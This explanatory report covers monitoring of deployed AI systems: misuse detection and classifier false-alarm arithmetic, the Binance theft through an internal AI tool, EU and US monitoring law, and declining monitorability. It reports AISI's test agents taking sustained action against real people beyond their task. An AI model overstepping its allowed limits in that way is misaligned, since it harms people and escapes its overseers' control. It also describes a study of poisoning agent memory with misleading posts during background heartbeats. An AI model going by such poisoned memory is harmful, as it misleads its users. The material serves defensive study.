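A wider review therefore covers a whole conversation or, for an agent, every step of a task. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer is now commonly a language model, used alongside traditional security and network monitoring. It examines the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes as it works), or both. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March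 2026. It found that high-risk users stood out by their orchestration, meaning how they coordinated the AI's work, and no longer by their technical skill. A single prompt would rarely reveal this coordination, which is a reason to review more widely.

People investigate the most serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share it with governments or the public.

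### What the companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and attempts to copy its models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

Monitoring stopped these operations, but often after they had done serious harm. Suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, attackers collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In one intrusion, attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems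 in roughly three hours.

For about three weeks, one attacker used a victim's stolen API key (the password that lets software use a hosted model) to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key seem to come from a paying customer. The customer may be able to notice the theft more easily than the supplier, because it knows how much its software should be using the model. An idle system should make no requests, so even one request made with its key is suspicious.

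Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is. The count of 832 bans doesn't show how many attackers escaped notice or how many users were banned by mistake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of it.

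OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an earlier report on ten cases, describes how the company refined its defences after each operation it disrupted. This is sensible, but it mainly improves detection of known methods.

### A hundred harmful conversations in ten million

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but most of its alarms are false because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

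If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need about 841 hours, or five months of one person's working time. The usual remedy is to have a larger and more expensive model check the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. Suppose the larger model catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows what then reaches the staff. Its last row uses a looser classifier, which catches 99% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

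| Method | Conversations the larger model reviews | Harmful ones reaching staff | Harmless ones reaching staff | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 95 | 10,000 | 841 hours |
| Classifier, then larger model | 10,095 | 86 | 200 | 24 hours |
| Looser classifier, then larger model | 100,098 | 89 | 2,000 | 174 hours |

The larger model removes 98% of the false alarms, and almost a third of the remaining alarms are correct. If each of its reviews costs two cents, checking the conversations flagged by the classifier costs about $200. Using the larger model on all 10 million conversations would cost $200,000 and produce 200,000 false alarms, because it wrongly flags harmless conversations more often than the classifier does. The combination works well because a harmless conversation reaches staff only if both models wrongly flag it.

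But the company now misses 14 harmful conversations instead of five. With the looser classifier, it would take 150 more hours of staff time to catch three or four of them. That time would be well spent if the harm was help with a biological weapon, but not if it was spam.

The example also assumes that the larger model correctly clears 98% of the harmless conversations that the classifier flagged. Those conversations are likely to be harder to judge than most. If the larger model wrongly flags 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms reach staff instead of 200. A company should therefore measure the larger model's error rate on conversations that the classifier has flagged, since its error rate on ordinary traffic will be misleadingly low.

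Looking at whole accounts as well as single conversations can also help. If a harmless user has 20 conversations, there is about a 2% chance that the classifier flags at least one, but only about a one in 5,000 chance that it flags two or more. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. For example, a pharmacist who asks about poisons every week could trigger the classifier every week.

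A second stage also takes time, so some harmful conversations will finish before the larger model or a person reviews them. Blocking everything the classifier flags would avoid this delay but interrupt 10,000 harmless conversations. The company could immediately block only the flagged conversations where the classifier's score is very high or the possible harm is very severe, and send the rest for review.

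In a real service, nobody knows that there are 100 harmful conversations. The five that the classifier misses are among the nearly 10 million that it did not flag. Staff who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one.

AISI had a similar difficulty when it counted models' attempts to cheat in tests. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and ran it on examples of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many attempts the monitor missed. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds. Companies' misuse figures need the same caution, particularly since known examples may be easier to detect than the rest.

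### Security while a system is idle

Security checks on a stored model begin with its files. The hash described earlier will reveal a change to the weights if the hospital compares it with a value it can trust. Anyone who can replace the weights file can probably also replace a hash stored beside it, so the hospital should keep the reference value elsewhere, under another person's control.

The hospital should also hash the configuration, including the alert threshold, the software settings and the list of data the system may use. Someone could stop the sepsis model's alerts by raising the alert threshold, without changing the weights. Staff also change configurations for good reasons, so a mismatch is suspicious only if no approved change explains it. The hospital should repeat both checks just before it turns the model back on, whatever earlier checks found.

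To detect theft, the hospital needs a record of who opened the file, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. Such records are especially useful while a model is idle. Between April and July, nothing should be reading the weights except perhaps a nightly backup program, so any other access needs explaining. The rare-event problem almost disappears because there is so little legitimate activity to mistake for an attack. Under Statement 38, agencies should encrypt stored data and monitor access to data, but this does not include checking that stored weights are unaltered.

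A system can also become insecure without any change to its files, when someone discloses a flaw in software it depends on. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit newly patched flaws before everyone has installed the patch. Some also target LiteLLM, which connects software to many different models, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A system that is running but unused is particularly exposed, since attackers can reach it over the network and no user is there to notice anything odd. Switching it off removes the immediate danger, but the flaw will still be there when it is switched back on unless someone has installed the patch.

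The hospital therefore needs a list of the software in every system, including stored ones, and someone to check the list against new security notices. If a notice matches, that person should disconnect the system or install the patch. A patch can change how a system behaves, so the hospital should rerun its probes and record new hashes afterwards. If the system was running before the patch came out, staff should search the logs for signs that someone had already exploited the flaw.

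The comparison should happen whenever a notice appears, because a monthly check could leave a flaw open for weeks. The fast intrusion in Anthropic's report took three hours.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to break into the cryptocurrency exchange and steal about $6.3 billion. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already gathered information about the engineer's duties and colleagues.

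In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and arranged several rounds of fake interviews that ended with a coding test containing malware. On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. On October 29 they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

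Probes and drift tests would probably have found nothing wrong with the AI tool, because the attackers could misuse it while it worked normally. The best chance to stop them may have been in the nine days before the theft. If Binance had a log that linked each of the tool's actions to the account that requested it, the log might have shown one engineer's account accessing two colleagues' systems. By October 29, only an automatic limit on transfers could have acted in time, since human review in most organisations takes at least four minutes from alarm to decision.

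Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). The June infection suggests that cleaning one computer may not end an attack. After such an incident, a company should also check which AI tools the affected person could use and what those tools could reach. The check should include unused agents, because they may still have access rights.

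### The privacy objection and the replies to it

Monitoring on this scale intrudes on many people who have done nothing wrong. In the example above, software examines 10 million conversations to find fewer than 100 harmful ones. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Rao and colleagues say models will increasingly handle private information, for example in therapy apps. One person at their workshops asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy.

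False alarms are unlikely to affect all users equally. The harmless conversations that most resemble harmful ones might come from a nurse asking about a fatal dose, or a victim describing an assault. A stranger would then read the conversations of people with a lot to lose from exposure.

Mistakes can also have lasting consequences, because a company may ban an innocent user or give that person's details to the authorities. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little information about how developers respond to breaches of their policies, or whether they explain their decisions and hear appeals. Stored conversations are also a target for criminals. Those in Anthropic's report typically went straight to databases for customer data after breaking in. Courts may demand the records too. Even if nobody misuses them, users who expect to be watched may stop asking questions they need answered.

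One reply is that companies can learn a lot without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio analyses conversations in aggregate and shows analysts only general patterns. A method like this could reveal thousands of similar scam messages, for example.

Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. They also say that the tool can't definitively determine what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. The trade-off matters most for rare harms. If analysts could see only groups of at least 1,000 similar conversations, 100 harmful ones would never appear as a group of their own. Aggregate analysis can therefore supplement classifiers but not replace them. Some users will also object to software processing their conversations, even if no person reads them.

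Companies can also delete conversations quickly so that nobody can later steal or demand them. But some attacks develop slowly. If Binance had kept its logs for only 30 days, the evidence from June would have been gone before the fake interviews in September. A company could delete the text after a month and keep a record of times, accounts and actions for a year. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user.

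Another safeguard is to limit who can read conversations. Statement 38 restricts human review to authorised users, and a company can also log every conversation reviewers open. This protects people's conversations from curious employees, but not from a company that decides to use them for something else. Limiting access can also slow legitimate work, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read while looking for faults.

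The objection is convincing against letting staff browse conversations freely or keeping the full text for years. It is weaker against an automatic search for a few very severe harms, where staff read only what a second check has confirmed as suspicious. In the worked example, that check cuts the number of harmless conversations staff read from 10,000 to 200, which protects privacy and saves money. The case for monitoring weakens as a company adds less serious offences to the search, because each addition exposes more innocent people to prevent less harm.

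### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Reviewing an agent's work is useful only if the work contains evidence of what the agent is doing. AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

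In May 2026 the institute examined how oversight might deteriorate as AI develops. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces that study, which drew on 25 interviews with experts. In December Taylor and colleagues reported that the institute had since tested new models before their release and found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

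These results come from tests, so they don't show how many real incidents monitors now miss. The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* is more encouraging about the present. It found that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions, and that leading models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a method can work fairly well while the conditions it needs are getting worse. The paper warns that monitorability may be fragile if developers change how they train models or keep making them larger.

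The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns that technical and commercial pressures could end developers' ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Process supervision, which trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as its final answer, could make the model safer in some respects but its reasoning less useful to a monitor. The brief accepts that process supervision may still prove worth that loss.

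Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", by releasing slightly weaker models or spending more to run them, so that agents can still be monitored. Companies may be reluctant to do this if their competitors don't.

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that its own agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it then added real-time monitoring, tightened restrictions on the agents' internet access and reassessed the design of the tests. Those restrictions limit what an agent can do even when the monitor misses something.

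## From 2024: monitoring as a legal duty

AISI chose to tighten its monitoring after the August 2026 incident, but the EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of some AI systems in the European Union to monitor them. The Act, in force since August 1, 2024, sets stricter duties for systems that could do more harm, and most of its monitoring duties concern the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, before most of those duties had taken effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old wording beside the new.

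The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first covers products, such as medical devices and lifts, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and that an outside body must assess before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A sepsis model sold in Europe as a medical device would normally fall under Annex I, and software that ranks job applicants under Annex III.

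### The provider's monitoring system and plan

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a post-market monitoring system, meaning all the provider's arrangements for learning from the product's use after sale. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

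The word "actively" seems to rule out waiting for complaints. But the provider must analyse the results, while the hospital holds the best evidence, which is its patients' outcomes. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" supply, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". A provider that wants outcomes from every hospital will probably have to ask for them in its contracts.

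The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation, which authorities can inspect. Under the original Act, the Commission had until February 2, 2026, to adopt a compulsory template and a list of what each plan had to contain. The amendment removed the power to adopt these, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also lists this guidance.

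The plan is still compulsory. The European Union justified the change by saying that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisations. That is a good reason not to impose one method on both sepsis models and recruitment software, but the EU could have left the method open and still required every provider to state in its plan how often it checks the system, how much decline it accepts and who acts on an alarm. Authorities may now have to compare plans that cover different things.

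Medical device makers and other companies that already monitor products under certain other EU laws can add the AI elements to their existing arrangements instead of setting up a second system.

### Logs and the deployer's duties

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs should help people spot risks, support the provider's monitoring and let the deployer follow the system's operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the results.

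Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. A lender that predicts default within two years but keeps logs for only six months could delete a log 18 months before knowing the outcome. Given the system's purpose, the lender should probably keep its logs longer, but the Act doesn't specify how long. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority investigating an old failure might find the monitoring plan but no record of what the system did.

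Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation based on the provider's instructions. Those instructions must cover any necessary maintenance and how often to do it. If they are vague, it is unclear what monitoring the deployer must do.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system may pose a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor, and the authority, without undue delay. A European hospital that turned off a model, as Michigan did in April 2020, might therefore also have to report its decision if it considered a large number of false alerts a risk to health. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

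Banks get different treatment. A bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the deployer's duty to monitor.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Near misses do not count. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The latest permitted date depends on the type of incident:

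- **Two days** for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Ten days** for a death. Here the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.
- **Fifteen days** for other serious incidents.

These time limits start on the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule would matter for a hosted model, because quickly restoring an old version might destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

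The deadlines don't help when nobody notices a failure. The Epic sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at Michigan, but a doctor could have seen each missed case as a difficult diagnosis. Even when a patient dies, it is hard to show that an alert would have saved them.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis model contributed to a death, the manufacturer would report the death under medical device law instead. Most companies that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models will report to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to national authorities.

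### When the duties start

An EU law can be in force for years before its duties apply. Sources give different start dates for the monitoring duties, partly because the amendment changed how the Act sets the dates. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start for incident reporting. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for Annex I systems. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as having applied to many Annex I products since August 2, 2026.

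The disagreement comes from a change to Article 113. The old version delayed the rule that classifies Annex I products as high-risk, and all "corresponding obligations", until August 2027. The new version delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in those sections, so their dates are clear. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which applies from the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. On a literal reading, the amendment brought monitoring of Annex I products forward by a year while delaying the rules in Sections 1 to 3.

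That reading is correct about the formal date, but the date has little practical effect because Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Article 72 also requires providers to measure compliance with technical requirements that do not apply yet.

Article 111 is even stronger evidence. It exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the "date of application of Chapter III", unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices, so these systems are also exempt from Articles 72 and 73. The quoted phrase is ambiguous because one section of Chapter III has applied since August 2025, but it most naturally refers to the new dates for high-risk systems. On that reading, Latvijas Banka's dates are right in practice.

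| Duty | Annex III uses, such as recruitment | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and deployer's monitoring (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Provider's monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73), formal date | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| The same duties, first practical effect | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The last row is an interpretation. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft supports the later dates because it describes the classification rules and their "corresponding obligations" as postponed together. However, the Commission wrote the draft before the amendment became law.

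The exemption for older systems could last indefinitely. A provider that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without taking on the new duties. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities. Providers and deployers of those systems must comply by August 2, 2030.

This exemption rests on the assumption that an unchanged design needs no new scrutiny, but drift can degrade a model that nobody has altered. Lee and colleagues' model got sharply worse when hospitals changed their diagnosis codes. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because a provider that discovers drift may hesitate to redesign its system if a significant change would bring the full set of duties, including a new assessment.

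Enforcement may lag as well. The Act's rules on national authorities have applied since August 2, 2025. But *The EU AI Act* (2026), from the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, reports that in July 2026 most member states were not on track to have their market surveillance authorities in place by August 2, 2026, when those authorities gained enforcement powers.

### Does "throughout their lifetime" include idle periods?

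Article 72 requires providers to collect data on the performance of their high-risk systems "throughout their lifetime". The Act doesn't define "lifetime", so it is open to interpretation whether this includes months when a system is idle.

Wording elsewhere in the Act supports a broad reading. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", so the lawmakers knew how to limit a duty to periods of use and did not do so in Article 72. The Act also defines performance as a system's "ability" to achieve its purpose. A stored sepsis model can lose that ability between April and July without scoring any patients. The provider can also collect data from sources other than the deployer, so it can still have data to examine when nobody at one hospital is using the model.

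The definition of post-market monitoring, however, may not cover idle systems. It refers to activities to collect and review "experience gained from the use" of systems, and an idle system provides no new experience. A provider could argue that it meets its duty by analysing all the use that occurs.

The two passages are easiest to reconcile if the provider's duty continues during idle periods but doesn't require any particular test. If one of a provider's 200 hospital customers turned the model off, the provider would have to keep analysing results from the other 199, but it would not have to send probes to the stored copy. If those results showed that new diagnosis codes had made the model worse, the provider would have to act and also warn the hospital that had turned it off.

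The hospital's own duty is narrower because Article 26 concerns the system's "operation", and a stored model is not operating. It is harder to say whether a system on standby, or running without requests, is in operation, since its data feeds and software are still working.

Logging raises a similar problem. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events over its lifetime, so its logs could cover a change to the alert threshold made while the model is on standby. But the stricter list of what biometric systems must record is tied to each period of use. A police force could record every search its face-recognition system made but not record that an employee altered the database between searches. The list does not mention such a change, though the general rule may require a record of it because it could create a risk.

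The Act also requires deployers to suspend risky systems, which leaves those systems idle, but it does not list what a deployer must check before resuming use. The provider could specify these checks in its instructions, for example by telling hospitals to compare current patients with the training data after any break of more than a month. The Act already requires deployers to follow the instructions, so the checks would become a legal duty without another change in the law.

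Before a system reaches its user, the Act requires importers and distributors to ensure that storage conditions don't jeopardise its compliance while they are responsible for it. The Act places no matching duty on a hospital that stores a system after using it.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission gave the code's signatories a year's grace before enforcement. That year ended on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

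The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Signatories commit to gathering information about a model's abilities and effects after release. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and anonymous reports, offering rewards for finding flaws, searching public forums and known malware, and using log analysis that protects users' privacy. A company that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

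Signatories also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models. This includes versions with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Models are exempt if they are at least as safe as another model whose risks the company has already assessed.

For its most capable models, a company must normally update its risk report to the AI Office at least every six months, a firmer schedule than Article 72 sets for high-risk systems. But the company can skip an update if neither the model nor its surroundings have changed significantly, or if it is about to release a more capable model. An older model that few people use may therefore get less attention, even if some hospitals still depend on it.

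The code largely matches Article 73's deadlines for serious incidents and adds a five-day limit for serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. This limit would apply even if the stolen model was idle, but the five days would start only once the company became aware of the theft.

The code is weaker than a law. The European Union describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and a company can choose another way to show that it complies.

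### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medical devices, relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer must generally report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again, so the American rules cover some near misses that Article 73 leaves out. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

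These rules suit a pump that stops or a battery that catches fire. They work less well for a model whose predictions slowly get worse, because people may not recognise a missing alert as a malfunction. The rules also apply only to devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from that category, so hospitals use some prediction tools that the FDA has never reviewed.

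Manufacturers face another difficulty when they try to fix drift. A significant change to a device normally requires a new FDA review, which discourages frequent retraining. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out future changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on data from new hospitals.
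2. The method for making and testing them, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow retraining when diagnosis codes change, provided the new version does at least as well on recent patients. This makes monitoring more useful, because the manufacturer can act quickly on what it finds. But the plans are optional, and only a small minority of AI devices on the American market have one. A plan also covers only the changes the manufacturer foresaw.

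In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request created no new duties. It asked which measures to use, where the data should come from, what should trigger a response and how clinicians' behaviour affects results.

### Who should bear the burden

Industry groups argue that existing controls are sufficient and that any extra surveillance should depend on risk. Manufacturers already have to run quality systems, investigate complaints, report harm and recall faulty products. A second system could duplicate that work, and a tool that sorts appointment requests doesn't need the same checks as one that detects sepsis.

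The EU has accepted part of this argument. Article 72 calls for proportionate monitoring, and the amendment requires the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, where existing product law makes some of the Act's duties unnecessary. The Commission can limit a duty only if the other law protects people at least as well. It can limit the logging rules on this basis, but not Article 72, Article 73 or the deployer's duty to monitor.

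The main official reason for postponing the high-risk rules gives the industry less support. The European Union blames the unexpectedly heavy burden on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. These delays are a reason to give companies more time, but not evidence that monitoring costs more than it is worth.

Hospitals object that they lack the means to check their suppliers' products. They can't see the training data, and few have staff who can test a model. Suppose a hospital uses 30 AI tools and checks 170 answers from each four times a year, at five minutes an answer. That would take 1,700 hours a year, or about ten months of one person's time. A small rural hospital could hardly repeat the detailed studies of sepsis and infection models at Michigan, which came from a large university hospital with its own researchers.

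A further objection, supported by good evidence, is that a system based on users' reports will miss a decline in performance that users don't notice. Staff who leave most of a model's alerts unacknowledged, as some did with the Epic model, are unlikely to notice that it has got worse. Even when users do complain, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the supplier may take weeks to recognise a real fault.

Part of the difficulty is that a single hospital may see too few cases to notice a decline. Suppose a model used to detect 80% of sepsis cases and now detects 60%. In a hospital with ten cases a month, it would detect six on average instead of eight. An unchanged model would detect six or fewer about one month in eight, so the staff would have little reason to report anything. If 100 such hospitals combined their results, they would see about 600 of 1,000 cases detected instead of 800, which is nearly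 16 standard errors below the old rate and could not plausibly be due to chance. Across those hospitals, the decline would cause about 200 more missed cases a month.

This favours giving the main duty to the provider, which can combine the results. Each hospital would need to supply only a small random sample of outcomes, which is more realistic than testing every product alone. But a provider has an interest in finding that its product works, so someone else should be able to check the combined results. Hospitals would also still have to watch for local problems, such as a broken data feed, that would not show up in an average across 100 hospitals.

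The industry's argument for basing monitoring on risk remains sound as long as regulators don't confuse risk with how often people use a system. If a provider decides how often to check a model by how many predictions it makes, it will check a standby model least during the idle period just before the hospital has to rely on it.

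## From 2025: agents that act when nobody is using them

The number of user requests is an especially poor guide to how closely to monitor an agent, because an agent can work all weekend without receiving one. Suppose the hospital's main office has an agent that sorts email, keeps the calendar and drafts replies. The staff leave at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 8 a.m. on Monday. If a heartbeat wakes the agent every half hour, it runs 124 times in those 62 hours.

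### What happens at each wake-up

The open-source agent OpenClaw has a heartbeat that goes off every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each cycle works like this:

1. The timer goes off. The software skips the run if the time is outside the permitted hours, if another scheduled job is running, or if the agent's checklist is empty.
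2. Otherwise the software sends the model a standing instruction, in the form of a user's message, to read the checklist and follow it. A typical item is to look for anything urgent in the inbox.
3. The model reads messages, the calendar or a news feed. It may also call tools to send an email, run a program or change a file, including the files that hold its long-term memory.
4. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed all-clear reply, which the software hides. Otherwise it writes an alert.
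5. The agent does nothing more until the timer goes off again.

A scheduled job can also wake the agent, for instance to prepare a briefing at 7 a.m., as can a background task when it finishes. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a similar product, called pulse, whose heartbeat prompt lets the model choose to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Letta Code, another similar product, can store prompts that start new runs later.

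"Idle" therefore means that the user is inactive, though the agent may still be working. OpenClaw's idle timer measures the time since the last message from a person, and heartbeats don't reset it. The software could class a conversation as idle even though the agent had read 50 emails in it since Friday.

The user may see none of this work. Heartbeats create no task record, and the web chat hides both the standing instruction and the all-clear replies. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send a heartbeat's alerts to an outside channel such as WhatsApp. The runs can still appear in the underlying transcript, but someone has to look for them there.

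A background run can also affect the service people get afterwards. OpenClaw warns that if an owner picks a smaller, cheaper model for heartbeats, that model may still be in use for the next conversation. The office staff could then get worse answers on Monday even though nobody had changed the settings since Friday.

Heartbeats can also stop silently. If the owner sets the permitted hours as 08:00 to 08:00, intending a full day, OpenClaw treats the window as empty and skips every run. To detect this, the office needs a separate program that stores the times when the agent should run and raises an alarm if the log has no entry for one of them.

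*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) uses the word "heartbeat" for something else, a small message that an agent sends regularly to show that it is still running. The protocol recommends sending it from the agent's main work loop, with a counter that rises whenever the work advances, because a separate process could keep reporting that the agent was healthy while it was stuck.

### How misleading posts get into an agent's memory

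By default, OpenClaw runs its heartbeats in the same session as the user's conversations, so what the agent reads in the background can affect its later answers. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens.

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and connected five OpenClaw agents to it. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personalities, from bold to sceptical. They wrote nine misleading posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted fictional financial services with a hidden weakness, and three cited scientific papers that don't exist. The posts contained ordinary misinformation, with no hidden commands to the agents.

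In the first experiment, an agent read a post during a heartbeat and was immediately asked a related question by its user. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the bold agent gave a misleading answer 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. Agreement among the commenters had more effect than the moderator's status. Letting the agents search the web did not reliably help, partly because they could choose not to search.

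The next two experiments tested whether the misinformation lasted. After the heartbeat, the agent did unrelated tasks, and in most runs the user then asked it to save what it had learned. The researchers started a new session and asked a related question. In one experiment the agent read only the misleading post, and in the other it browsed a forum where one post in 20 was misleading. The table gives the results for agents without web search.

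| User's request before the session ended | Single post: saved | Single post: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request to save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
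| Request to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

With web search, the two highest rates of misleading answers fell from 76% to 42% and from 18% to 11%.

The results for one post in 20 are a better guide to everyday use, since an agent rarely reads only one post. They are imprecise, though, because each figure comes from 45 runs (five agents times nine posts). The 18% figure is eight runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The odd drop from 18% to 13% in the saved column is a difference of two runs.

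The zeros in the first row are encouraging, because an agent that had saved nothing never gave the misleading answer in a new session. But OpenClaw can also save memories by itself before it shortens a long conversation, so an agent that runs for months might store misinformation without its user asking it to save anything.

The study was also limited to one small model, which also judged whether the answers were misleading, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. They expect the same weakness wherever a heartbeat reads text from outsiders, including email, but tested only the forum. They used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February removes all-clear heartbeats from the session's transcript, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background work and conversations share a session.

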